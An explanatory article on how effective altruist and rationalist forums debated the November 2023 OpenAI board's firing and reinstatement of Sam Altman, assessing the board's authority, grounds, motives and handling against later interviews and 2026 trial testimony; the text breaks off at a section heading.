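# Effective altruist post-mortems on the OpenAI board crisis

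## The five days at OpenAI and the forums that argued about them

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, and it has its own charities, funders and online forum. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, so losing two seats on the board of a leading AI company mattered a good deal to them.

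Effective altruists have argued about the crisis ever since, along with the rationalist community, an overlapping group centered on the website LessWrong and focused on clear reasoning and the risks of AI. Part of the argument is about whether the board had good reason to remove Altman. Part is about how the directors prepared, announced, explained and defended the firing. The rest is about whether effective altruists should have been helping to govern OpenAI at all.

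### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, the founders had also considered a government project and a venture-backed start-up. They thought the first unworkable, and rejected the second because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the kind of AI they hoped to build. They set out to raise $1 billion, but within four years it was clear that this would not pay for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take private money, with a cap on its profits. According to Fortune (2023), the aim was to limit the financial upside while keeping close control over the technology's effects on society. Microsoft later invested more than $10 billion.

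The nonprofit's board kept control of OpenAI. The directors could hire and fire the chief executive, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly software that can reason as people do, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had warned investors that it owed them no profit. Directors served without pay, and the independent ones held no shares. Less than two months before the firing, Platformer's writer asked Toner on stage whether she would use the board's power to halt work on artificial general intelligence, and she demurred. OpenAI has since reorganised, and its *Built to benefit everyone* describes a foundation that controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

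The board had shrunk to six members during 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March, two other directors also left, and the remaining members could not agree on replacements. Three of the six worked for OpenAI.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the firing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his post and his seat | Chief executive again, without a seat |
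| Greg Brockman | President and board chairman | Lost the chair, then resigned | Back at OpenAI, without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Backed it, then recanted | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Backed it | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University policy centre | Backed it | Resigned |
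| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Backed it | Resigned |

McCauley had been a director since November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026) in its report on her testimony at a later trial. Toner joined in 2021, according to her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She had once worked at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest funder associated with effective altruism. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI had come with a board seat. McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

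### The quarrel over a research paper

In October 2023, Toner's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had co-written about how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It explored the use of costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if they back down. A government might bind itself with a public commitment, for instance, or invest in testing facilities before anyone asks for them. Most of the paper dealt with states, but one of its three case studies covered companies that release language models. According to The Decoder's article *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype generated by OpenAI's ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have started. It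 praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, for holding back its own chatbot, Claude.

In an email seen by The New York Times (2023), Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper. He wrote that it was dangerous to the company because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies.

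Altman then tried to get Toner off the board. In December, Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) gave the fullest early account, based on people familiar with the directors' thinking. They said Altman approached directors separately and gave some of them the impression that the others already wanted Toner to resign. By their account, he told some that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", a characterisation McCauley resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson said this differed significantly from Altman's recollection. The sources were anonymous and close to one side, so their account should be treated with some caution. But according to the same report, Altman offered during negotiations over his return to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views, which would be hard to explain if the whole story were invented.

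Toner's seat could decide who controlled the board. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever voted together, they had three of the six votes, enough to block a decision but not to win one. If Toner had resigned, the three would have outnumbered the remaining two directors and could have filled every vacancy. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, argued in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog that a temporary majority would have let Altman appoint friendly directors until he had a permanent one, and that the board was the only check on him. Gwern was inferring Altman's motives, but the vote count doesn't depend on them. It does depend on Sutskever voting with Altman. Altman had cut Sutskever's responsibilities that October, and Sutskever had been taking his complaints to other directors. With Sutskever on the other side, the count became four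 to two against Altman.

The paper was not the only cause of the crisis. Bloomberg's sources described months of worry about Altman's manoeuvring and how open he was with the board. On LessWrong, a reader of *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* complained that the Times had implied, without quite saying so, that the paper set off the crisis.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

The directors told almost nobody in advance. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023), compiled by Zvi, a blogger whom both forums read closely, puts the firing at 3:28 pm Eastern time on Friday, on a video call that excluded Brockman. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's executives had one minute's notice of the public announcement. The board wrote in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023) that Altman "was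 not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him, but it gave no example. The directors removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours. When employees at a staff meeting asked Sutskever whether this was a coup, he said he understood the word but disagreed with it, and called the firing "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

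On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. Microsoft joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return, and the directors had until 5 pm Pacific time to resign. They let that deadline pass, and did the same with another on Sunday.

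Altman came to the office that Sunday at the invitation of Murati and other executives, and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge. The directors do not seem to have been in the building. Murati was trying to rehire him, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had publicly favoured slowing AI development. In a memo to staff, all four directors called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Shear said he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting, and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He promised an independent investigation. During his three days in the job he threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account in an AI newsletter.

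The matter was settled in practice on Monday 20 November. At 2:53 am Eastern time Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, with colleagues to follow. At 8:15 am Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Staff then signed a letter demanding that every director resign, that two new independent directors take over and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. They also wrote that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, and had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Murati and Sutskever were among the first twelve names. The early count was 505 of 770 employees, and many commentaries still give that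 figure or one near it. By the end of the day it had reached 747, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The count shows how completely the board had lost the staff, but it is a poorer guide to what they thought of Altman, since they had seen no evidence either way and a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion had been due to close within weeks.

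Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that it had agreed "in principle" to Altman's return. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Their first job was to choose a larger board of up to nine. Altman had wanted a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but the outgoing directors refused to give one. They also insisted that D'Angelo stay. One person told Bloomberg this was partly so that someone on the board would remember what had happened.

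### Where the arguing took place

Most of the post-mortems appeared on two public discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum. Anyone can register and post, many people use pseudonyms, and a good number use both sites. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Users with a lot of karma cast heavier votes.

Someone unfamiliar with the forum can easily misread these scores, as an exchange on 22 November shows. A user of the EA Forum asked whether sexism had played a part, since both women on the board were leaving it. Within minutes the comment stood at −14, and its writer took this as the movement's verdict. Another user pointed out that two people with heavy votes could have done it. A third explained that a single strong vote could in theory be worth 16 points, though nobody seemed to have got past about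 10. The forum tallies agreement votes separately and gives each the same weight. By the time one reader checked, the comment had 69 votes and a karma of 1. The forum also folds any comment with karma below −9 into a single line. High scores in these threads show what active, long-standing users wanted others to read, not what effective altruists as a whole thought.

Larks (2023) opened the main EA Forum thread, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, on the day of the firing by posting the board's announcement. The next day SiebeRozendal noted that two of the four remaining directors had EA ties, and JWS warned that Silicon Valley, until then friendly to the movement, might turn against it. Opinion split early. andrewpei was glad that something other than shareholder value had guided the decision, if safety really was the reason. Fermi–Dirac Distribution called the board's behaviour "grossly unprofessional"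 and pointed out that bettors on the prediction market Manifold gave Altman a 50 per cent chance of getting his job back.

Hardly anyone in the thread knew what had happened. One of the higher-scoring comments relayed an anonymous Reddit post by someone who claimed to be close to the situation, but Chris Leong doubted it after reading that person's other posts. JWS withdrew two claims within hours as new reports came in, and decided to step back from the thread after a rebuke from John G. Halstead. On 24 November, a user named Pablo wrote that there had been no evidence for the charge of unprofessional conduct when it was made, and that new evidence pointed the other way. Judgments from that first week reflect only what had been reported when they were made. On LessWrong, the discussion gathered under Zvi's posts, which grew into a series as more reporting came out; *OpenAI: Leaks Confirm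 the Story* lists three earlier instalments.

Fermi–Dirac Distribution, who had condemned the board on the second day, asked for something more orderly, a postmortem "from an EA perspective", in *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO "in principle"* (2023), posted on the EA Forum on 22 November. The user wrote that the movement had held two seats on "the board of arguably the most important company of the century" and had lost them after days of embarrassment, and that a postmortem would help the community understand how that happened.

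Readers quickly argued over an early title that described the EAs as being out. Some commenters thought it tribal. Others found it accurate and relevant because Toner and McCauley also sat on the boards of important EA organisations, where their judgment would still matter. Fermi–Dirac Distribution changed the title after learning that Summers had once said he liked effective altruism. When one commenter wrote that "we at least were the good guys", another objected that nobody knew whether the directors' views represented the movement's, and suggested that the directors might have been good guys "as concerned humans" and bad guys "as board members".

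The post did not name anyone to write the postmortem. The answers came in more threads and in essays by individual members. Much of the evidence those writers needed came out even later. Toner first spoke at length about the firing in a May 2024 interview, which Fortune (2024) covered, and jurors at the 2026 trial watched McCauley's testimony on video.

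## Whether the board had good reason to fire Altman

Someone who says that the board was right to fire Altman may mean that the directors had the authority to do it, that they had good reason to distrust him, that they acted for the sake of AI safety, or that dismissal was a proportionate response to his conduct. The forum threads often did not separate these claims, so an objection to one seemed to count against all of them.

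To defend the firing on its merits, one has to show that the board had the authority to remove Altman, that it had grounds to distrust him, and that no milder remedy would have worked. The firing would have been a coup if the first condition had failed, and a misuse of power if either of the others had. The defence doesn't require the directors to have been motivated by safety. A nonprofit board has to supervise its chief executive, and it can't do that if it can't believe what he tells it, whether he is hiding a dangerous model or a routine contract. A director with no opinion about AI risk could have voted against Altman for that reason alone.

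Many people on the EA Forum first asked a separate question, whether people who fear an AI catastrophe had any reason to be pleased. The safety motive matters for that question.

### Judgments made before the evidence

andrewpei, in the thread that Larks had opened, was glad of the firing only if safety was the reason for it. Take away the "if" and nothing in the comment supports the board.

A stronger argument came from the commenter who wrote on 22 November, in the thread that Fermi–Dirac Distribution had started, that "we at least were the good guys". The commenter argued that OpenAI's chief executive should not control the nonprofit's board or compromise its members' independence. This argument is about oversight, so it holds whether or not anyone on the board was thinking about safety. The commenter conceded in a later reply that the directors had overplayed their hand, but was willing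 to bet that more reasonable people would come round to their side over time.

The early attacks were just as mixed. On 19 November, Fermi–Dirac Distribution called the board's behaviour "grossly unprofessional" and its announcement "borderline defamatory", and warned that Altman could easily start a rival company. The charge of defamation concerns the board's grounds for distrust, because saying that Altman was not candid defames him only if it is untrue. Nobody in the thread could know whether it was. Another user, titotal, had read Lightcap's memo to staff, which ruled out malfeasance, and wrote that if it was accurate, the board had moved against Altman with nothing to support its case. That was a fair reading of the memo, but Lightcap was an executive trying to make sense of a decision he had not taken part in.

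On 24 November, Pablo replied to Fermi–Dirac Distribution that the charge of unprofessional conduct had lacked evidence and looked increasingly wrong, and pointed to a comment by Gwern. By then newspapers had reported Altman's quarrel with Toner. The reply was a sound answer to the claim that the directors had no grounds, and later disclosures have mostly strengthened it. It is a weaker answer to the charge of unprofessional conduct, since a board can have excellent grounds and still act unprofessionally, and some of what critics objected to, such as giving Microsoft a minute's notice, was public within days.

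Much more has come out since that exchange, and not all of it is the same kind of evidence.

| Date | What came out | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The board's announcement and its memo to staff | Allegation, without examples |
| November 2023 | Emmett Shear's account of the board's reasoning | Public statement by the interim chief executive |
| March 2024 | Summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale | Findings, as OpenAI summarised them |
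| May 2024 | Toner's interview, and her article with McCauley | Allegation, with some examples |
| May 2024 | Reply by Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers | Rebuttal from the new board |
| October 2025 | Ilya Sutskever's deposition | Sworn testimony |
| May 2026 | Witnesses in Musk v. Altman, including Altman | Sworn testimony |
| May 2026 | The verdict in that case | Finding that Musk had sued too late |

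### Authority

Hardly anyone disputed the board's authority to fire Altman. OpenAI had given the nonprofit's board the power to hire and fire the chief executive, and four of its six members used it. The user JWS, who criticised the board for much of that weekend, conceded on 20 November that it probably had the right to act. But JWS complained that the board was losing credibility and legitimacy by withholding its reasons, "regardless of the legal facts of the case".

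In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a formal review of the firing. A special committee chaired by Taylor and Summers, two of the new board's three members, had hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to conduct it. According to the summary, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, and found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman. The new board had just declared its full confidence in him and had little to gain from conceding this, which makes the finding more credible.

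Discretion protects bad decisions as well as good ones, however. A board can act within its powers and still misjudge the person it dismisses.

### Grounds for distrust

The board's November 2023 announcement accused Altman of not being consistently candid. In a memo to staff two days later, the directors claimed that his behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Neither document gave an example. The first specific incident reported in the press, Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board, came from anonymous sources.

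WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors had led to the firing, and that the announcement had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The lawyers could confirm that the directors distrusted Altman without deciding whether he deserved it, so someone could accept both findings and still believe that the directors had misjudged him. Taylor came closer to judging the directors when he told reporters that the review had concluded they acted in good faith, as O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press that month.

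OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, and readers on LessWrong drew different conclusions from it. One argued that the review was a whitewash, limited to the events of the firing and based on too few interviews. Another reasoned that WilmerHale must have found no lies, because lying to a board would surely require a chief executive's removal and the firm found that Altman's conduct did not require it. But a board can choose how to treat a lie, so a lawyer could find several and still say that dismissal was optional.

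In the May 2024 interview, Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright, and she gave her own examples. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. After her paper came out, she said, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

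Of these allegations, the one about ChatGPT drew the most attention and is probably the weakest. EA Forum readers pointed out that OpenAI had thought of the launch as a low-key research preview, and that the highest guess in a staff betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. The underlying model had been available to programmers for more than eight months. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, rejected this defence in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that a consumer product is different from a tool for programmers, and that the board should have known the consumer product was coming. He has a point, but OpenAI expected little from the release and so had an innocent reason not to brief its directors.

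The board not being told that Altman owned the Startup Fund is harder to explain. One EA Forum commenter thought it the most damning item on Toner's list, because keeping it from the board would have taken some active deceit. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in April 2024. This account is consistent with his statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. But the nonprofit's rules required that most directors have no stake in the for-profit company, and the other directors needed to know about the arrangement to judge whether he counted toward that majority. OpenAI's explanation doesn't account for why they weren't told.

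Toner based her case on a pattern of incidents. According to Fortune, she said that Altman could always give an innocuous explanation for each one, but that after years of this all four directors who fired him had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". This is a reasonable way to judge someone, since a series of plausible excuses can be grounds for distrust even when no single excuse is. But the case is hard to make to outsiders, who see only the incidents Toner felt free to describe and can answer them one at a time.

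Toner and McCauley also wrote about the firing that month in The Economist. According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024), they stood by the decision and cited reports from senior leaders that Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying" and engaged in behaviour that could be "characterized as psychological abuse". Their article did not name the leaders, so readers had to take the directors' word that they existed and had said this.

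Two of those leaders have since given evidence. Sutskever sat for a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and its contents emerged in October 2025. Some weeks before the firing, he had prepared a 52-page memo for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Most or all of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. These details come from *Helen Toner*, a partly machine-written wiki profile, and deserve some caution. The memo's central allegation is better sourced, because Sutskever confirmed it in court in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that he had written to the board about a "consistent pattern of lying" and about Altman pitting executives against one another.

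### The 2026 trial

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He brought two claims to trial in Oakland, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Neither claim was about the firing, but Musk's lawyers raised it to portray Altman as dishonest, and they played recorded depositions from people who had worked with him. Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyers chose which parts of the story to present to the jury, though not how the witnesses answered.

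Murati's evidence was the most specific. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft panel that reviewed potentially risky models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she answered "no". *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that she had gone to Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She also testified that by the autumn of 2023 Altman was "not always" candid with her, that he undermined her as chief technology officer and that he set executives against one another.

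Murati's account matters more than most of the earlier evidence because she was describing a statement Altman made to her, about a fact she checked. She had no loyalty to the old board, which replaced her as interim chief executive after one weekend, and she wanted Altman back at the time. However, she now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The conversation was also between the two of them, so another witness could say what the lawyers had advised but not what Altman had told her.

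It isn't clear whether the directors knew of this conversation when they voted. If they did not, it supports their judgment of Altman's character but was not one of their reasons for firing him. But they had had a similar experience themselves. Toner testified, again by video, that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of its main model, in November 2023 without review by the safety panel, and that Altman had told the directors no review was needed. According to the news site Local News Matters (2026), she also said that the directors had not known beforehand that OpenAI was releasing GPT-4, and that Microsoft had released a version of it without the panel's approval. She said she had grown used to the board "not being informed about things".

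When a lawyer asked Toner why the directors had voted to fire Altman, she told the court that there was no single cause. She listed his record on honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of the board's processes and concerns raised by two members of his management team. She said the process had started when Sutskever came to her with his worries. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives the fullest version of her answer.

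In her deposition, which the jury saw the next day, McCauley agreed with Toner on the main points. She said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership, including lies and resistance to oversight, and real doubts about whether it could trust what he said. She also described repeated crises caused by his behaviour. According to The Mendocino Voice, the directors were also hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty.

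Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023 who had no part in the firing, also had misgivings. She testified that a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest, gave her a bad feeling because the technology was speculative and the deal was unlike anything else the board had considered. But both men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the proposal, so her testimony is evidence that the proposal was questionable, not that they concealed anything. Zilis also has four children with Musk and once worked for him, so a jury could reasonably discount what she said about his opponents.

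Altman rejected these witnesses' description of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified on 12 May. When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Four people who worked closely with Altman have now made much the same complaint under oath, but their accounts are not independent. Toner and McCauley relied partly on Sutskever, who by his own account took most or all of his material from Murati. If Murati had been wrong about Altman, much of Sutskever's memo would have been wrong too. The directors saw some of Altman's conduct for themselves, including his campaign against Toner and what he told them about GPT-4 Turbo. Together with Murati's account of the conversation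 about the lawyers, this makes a strong case that the directors had good reason to distrust him. The case was much weaker on the evidence the public had in November 2023.

The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman did not settle whether the board had good reason to fire Altman. Its nine members deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). The verdict was a victory for OpenAI, but the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman was honest, whether the board was wrong to think he wasn't, or whether any of the witnesses to the firing was telling the truth.

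### Safety as the motive

Emmett Shear was the first person with inside knowledge to address the board's motive in public. When he took over as interim chief executive, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". One LessWrong reader argued that Shear would have said so plainly if safety had played no part, and that the word "specific" suggested a general disagreement he could not mention. Others thought that he might be lying for political reasons, or that the board had lied to him.

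Shear went on to say in the same sentence that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that", which makes that reading difficult. In a later interview, he said he saw no significant difference between Altman's and the board's beliefs about how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. WilmerHale reached the same conclusion from the documents, finding that the directors had not acted out of worry about whether the products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

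So the condition in andrewpei's comment was not met. Some people were pleased that the board had slowed OpenAI down, but the directors had not been trying to do that.

Taylor and Summers drew a bigger conclusion from the same finding. Replying to Toner and McCauley in The Economist on 30 May 2024, they wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024), a Reuters report, presented this as a reply to the former directors' allegation that safety concerns had made the firing necessary. But the former directors had defended the firing by arguing that Altman had made it impossible for the board to carry out its duty of independent oversight.

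Marcus called the Taylor and Summers article an attack on a straw man because the old board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, while the two new directors had refuted a charge about safety. He noted that they never used the word "candour" and left out WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust, which they must have known about because they had worked closely with the firm. He is right about the omission. He also inferred that Altman must have contributed to the breakdown, because OpenAI had not said that the board imagined it. That inference is weaker, since a company's silence in a carefully worded summary is thin evidence. The sworn testimony that has come out since supports his claim better.

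Taylor and Summers said Altman was forthcoming with them, but Toner and McCauley had described how he treated the old board over several years. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that a chief executive who has just survived dismissal would be expected to behave well towards his new supervisors. Taylor and Summers could therefore report their own experience truthfully without knowing how he had treated Toner.

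Safety was still part of the story. Several of the things Altman allegedly misreported were safety matters: OpenAI's formal safety processes, the review of GPT-4 Turbo, and the legal advice that Murati checked. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board candid and complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because a director can object to falsehoods about a safety review without believing that the model is dangerous. On 18 November, when most people in the thread were choosing between a safety dispute and personal misconduct, a user named Ben Chancey suggested that the board might be alleging dishonesty about safety-related commitments. His guess fits the later evidence better than any other in the thread.

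### Proportion

The evidence is divided on whether the board's distrust of Altman, even if well founded, justified firing him. WilmerHale's best-known finding was that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Supporters of each side have tended to quote the half of WilmerHale's finding they like. At least one headline reported that the investigation had cleared Altman. But the finding that his conduct did not require dismissal is faint praise, and it doesn't mean that dismissal was unjustified. Directors have wide discretion in cases where they are not obliged to fire someone but doing so would not be an abuse, and WilmerHale found that this was such a case.

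The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal counts against the directors' claim, in their memo to staff, that firing him was "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission. Their defenders would do better to drop that claim, since they need only show that the board had good reason to fire him.

After Toner's interview, one EA Forum commenter accepted her account for the sake of argument and listed the steps a board in that position could take. It could open an investigation, ask Altman for written answers on the points where it suspected him of dishonesty, check them against the facts, and give him concrete requirements to meet. It could then criticise him publicly and call on him to resign. Only if all of that failed would it have to choose between firing him and resigning itself. The commenter thought that firing him to the shock of his own employees was so counterproductive that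 it cast doubt on Toner's whole justification.

The list overlaps with WilmerHale's criticisms. The firm found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. This is partly a matter of execution, but it also bears on whether the firing was proportionate, because an inquiry would have shown the directors how bad the conduct was before they chose the penalty. Altman might have had good answers to some of the charges in Sutskever's memo.

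Sutskever said in his deposition that Altman had not seen the memo because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This could be an excuse, since anyone planning to remove a colleague in secret might say it, but the dispute over Toner's paper makes it more credible. By the directors' account, Altman had responded to criticism from one of them by telling the others untrue things to get rid of her. Toner said the board was already talking seriously about whether to fire him at the time. If he had succeeded during an inquiry, there might have been no majority left to receive its results. Zvi's readers on LessWrong encountered a blunter argument, that a board should consider dismissing someone who lies to it about important matters, and has no choice if the lies are meant to gain control of the board.

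That argument rules out any remedy that relies on Altman's cooperation or honest answers, but not every alternative to firing him. With four votes out of six, the directors could presumably have put him on leave while outside lawyers read the documents, which WilmerHale later did in only three months. Suspension would have carried risks, since Altman could still have rallied his allies. But it would have given the directors evidence to show staff and investors, which they lacked when those groups turned on them.

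The stakes also affect what counts as a proportionate response. McCauley testified that the directors increasingly doubted that they were exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A lapse in candour that a board might forgive at a furniture company is more serious when the directors' job is to make sure that a powerful technology benefits everyone. Safety therefore strengthens the case for the firing, even if the dispute was not about safety, because it gave the board more reason to insist on the truth.

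David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, argued along these lines at the trial. He told the jury that a nonprofit's board has a particular responsibility to choose and evaluate its chief executive, and may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was an expert witness for Musk, at $1,500 an hour. Murati's and Toner's testimony supports some of the assumptions he was given. However, conduct can be unacceptable without dismissal being the only possible response.

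Murati and Sutskever, the two executives with the most damaging things to say about Altman, both supported his return, so an opponent of the board can reasonably ask how bad he can have been. Neither withdrew their complaints, but both had come to think that losing the company would be worse than keeping him. Sutskever testified that he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

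WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the firing to ease OpenAI's internal management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. If it had caused only a few difficult weeks, replacing a chief executive whom the board could not believe would look like a sensible use of its discretion. But the board nearly lost the whole organisation, and even people who agreed with it about Altman decided that the firing wasn't worth it. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, later took the view that Altman's failings were not serious enough to justify dismissal, but that this had not been obvious at the time and the directors' decision was not so unreasonable. Whether the firing was proportionate therefore depends partly on whether the directors should have foreseen the revolt, and on how much of it they caused.

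## Whether the board carried out the firing badly

Even people who thought Altman deserved to be fired have mostly agreed that the directors went about it badly. Zvi, who took the board's side on the merits, still called its approach a massive strategic blunder. On the forums the usual charge was naivety, which covered several mistakes, and an excuse for one doesn't always excuse the others. The directors gave Microsoft and OpenAI's staff no warning, accused Altman of a lack of candour without publishing an example, and had no successor who was committed to the job. They said very little while Altman's allies talked all weekend, and they did not expect the staff to revolt.

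### Secrecy before the vote

On 19 November, in Larks's thread, titotal complained that the directors had ignored how the boards of billion-dollar companies behave. Such boards tell their partners about big decisions in advance and take some care to justify them, and titotal suspected that these customs existed for good reasons. SiebeRozendal replied that it was too early to judge and that the board probably had reasons for its unconventional choices.

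Toner explained the board's secrecy in May 2024 on The TED AI Show, a podcast. She said that once the four directors had decided to replace Altman, they were sure that as soon as he suspected it, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board and stop them from firing him. So they told almost no one except their lawyers.

This is a good reason for keeping the plan from Altman, Brockman and a staff of 770. It also partly justifies not telling Satya Nadella, who was close enough to Altman that telling him a week ahead might have amounted to telling Altman. But Nadella testified at the 2026 trial that a director should have contacted him before the firing, as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He had a stake in the case, because Musk was suing Microsoft too.

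But the directors had time to call Nadella before the announcement. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four signed the document ending Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November, and that the public heard on Friday afternoon. Once they had signed, Altman could no longer prevent a majority from forming, only try to break it up. A call to Nadella on Friday, an hour before the announcement, would have carried much less risk than a call the week before.

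More notice might only have given Nadella a head start. California Insider reports that by Saturday Microsoft's lawyers were already drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team. Nadella's other complaint is harder to rebut. He testified that even after the firing he could not get clear answers from the directors, and was left wondering whether "jealousies" lay behind it.

One LessWrong commenter thought the directors should have called all six board members together, told Altman and Brockman what they intended, and heard their response before voting. The commenter guessed that the directors feared Altman would persuade one of them to change sides, and asked whether anyone should make so large a decision with so little confidence in it. That fear doesn't prove the directors doubted their case, since a skilled persuader can win an argument against people who are right. But Sutskever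 did change sides within three days. If one meeting with Altman could have broken the majority, the directors had little reason to expect it to survive a weekend of pressure from his friends, investors and staff.

### An accusation without an example

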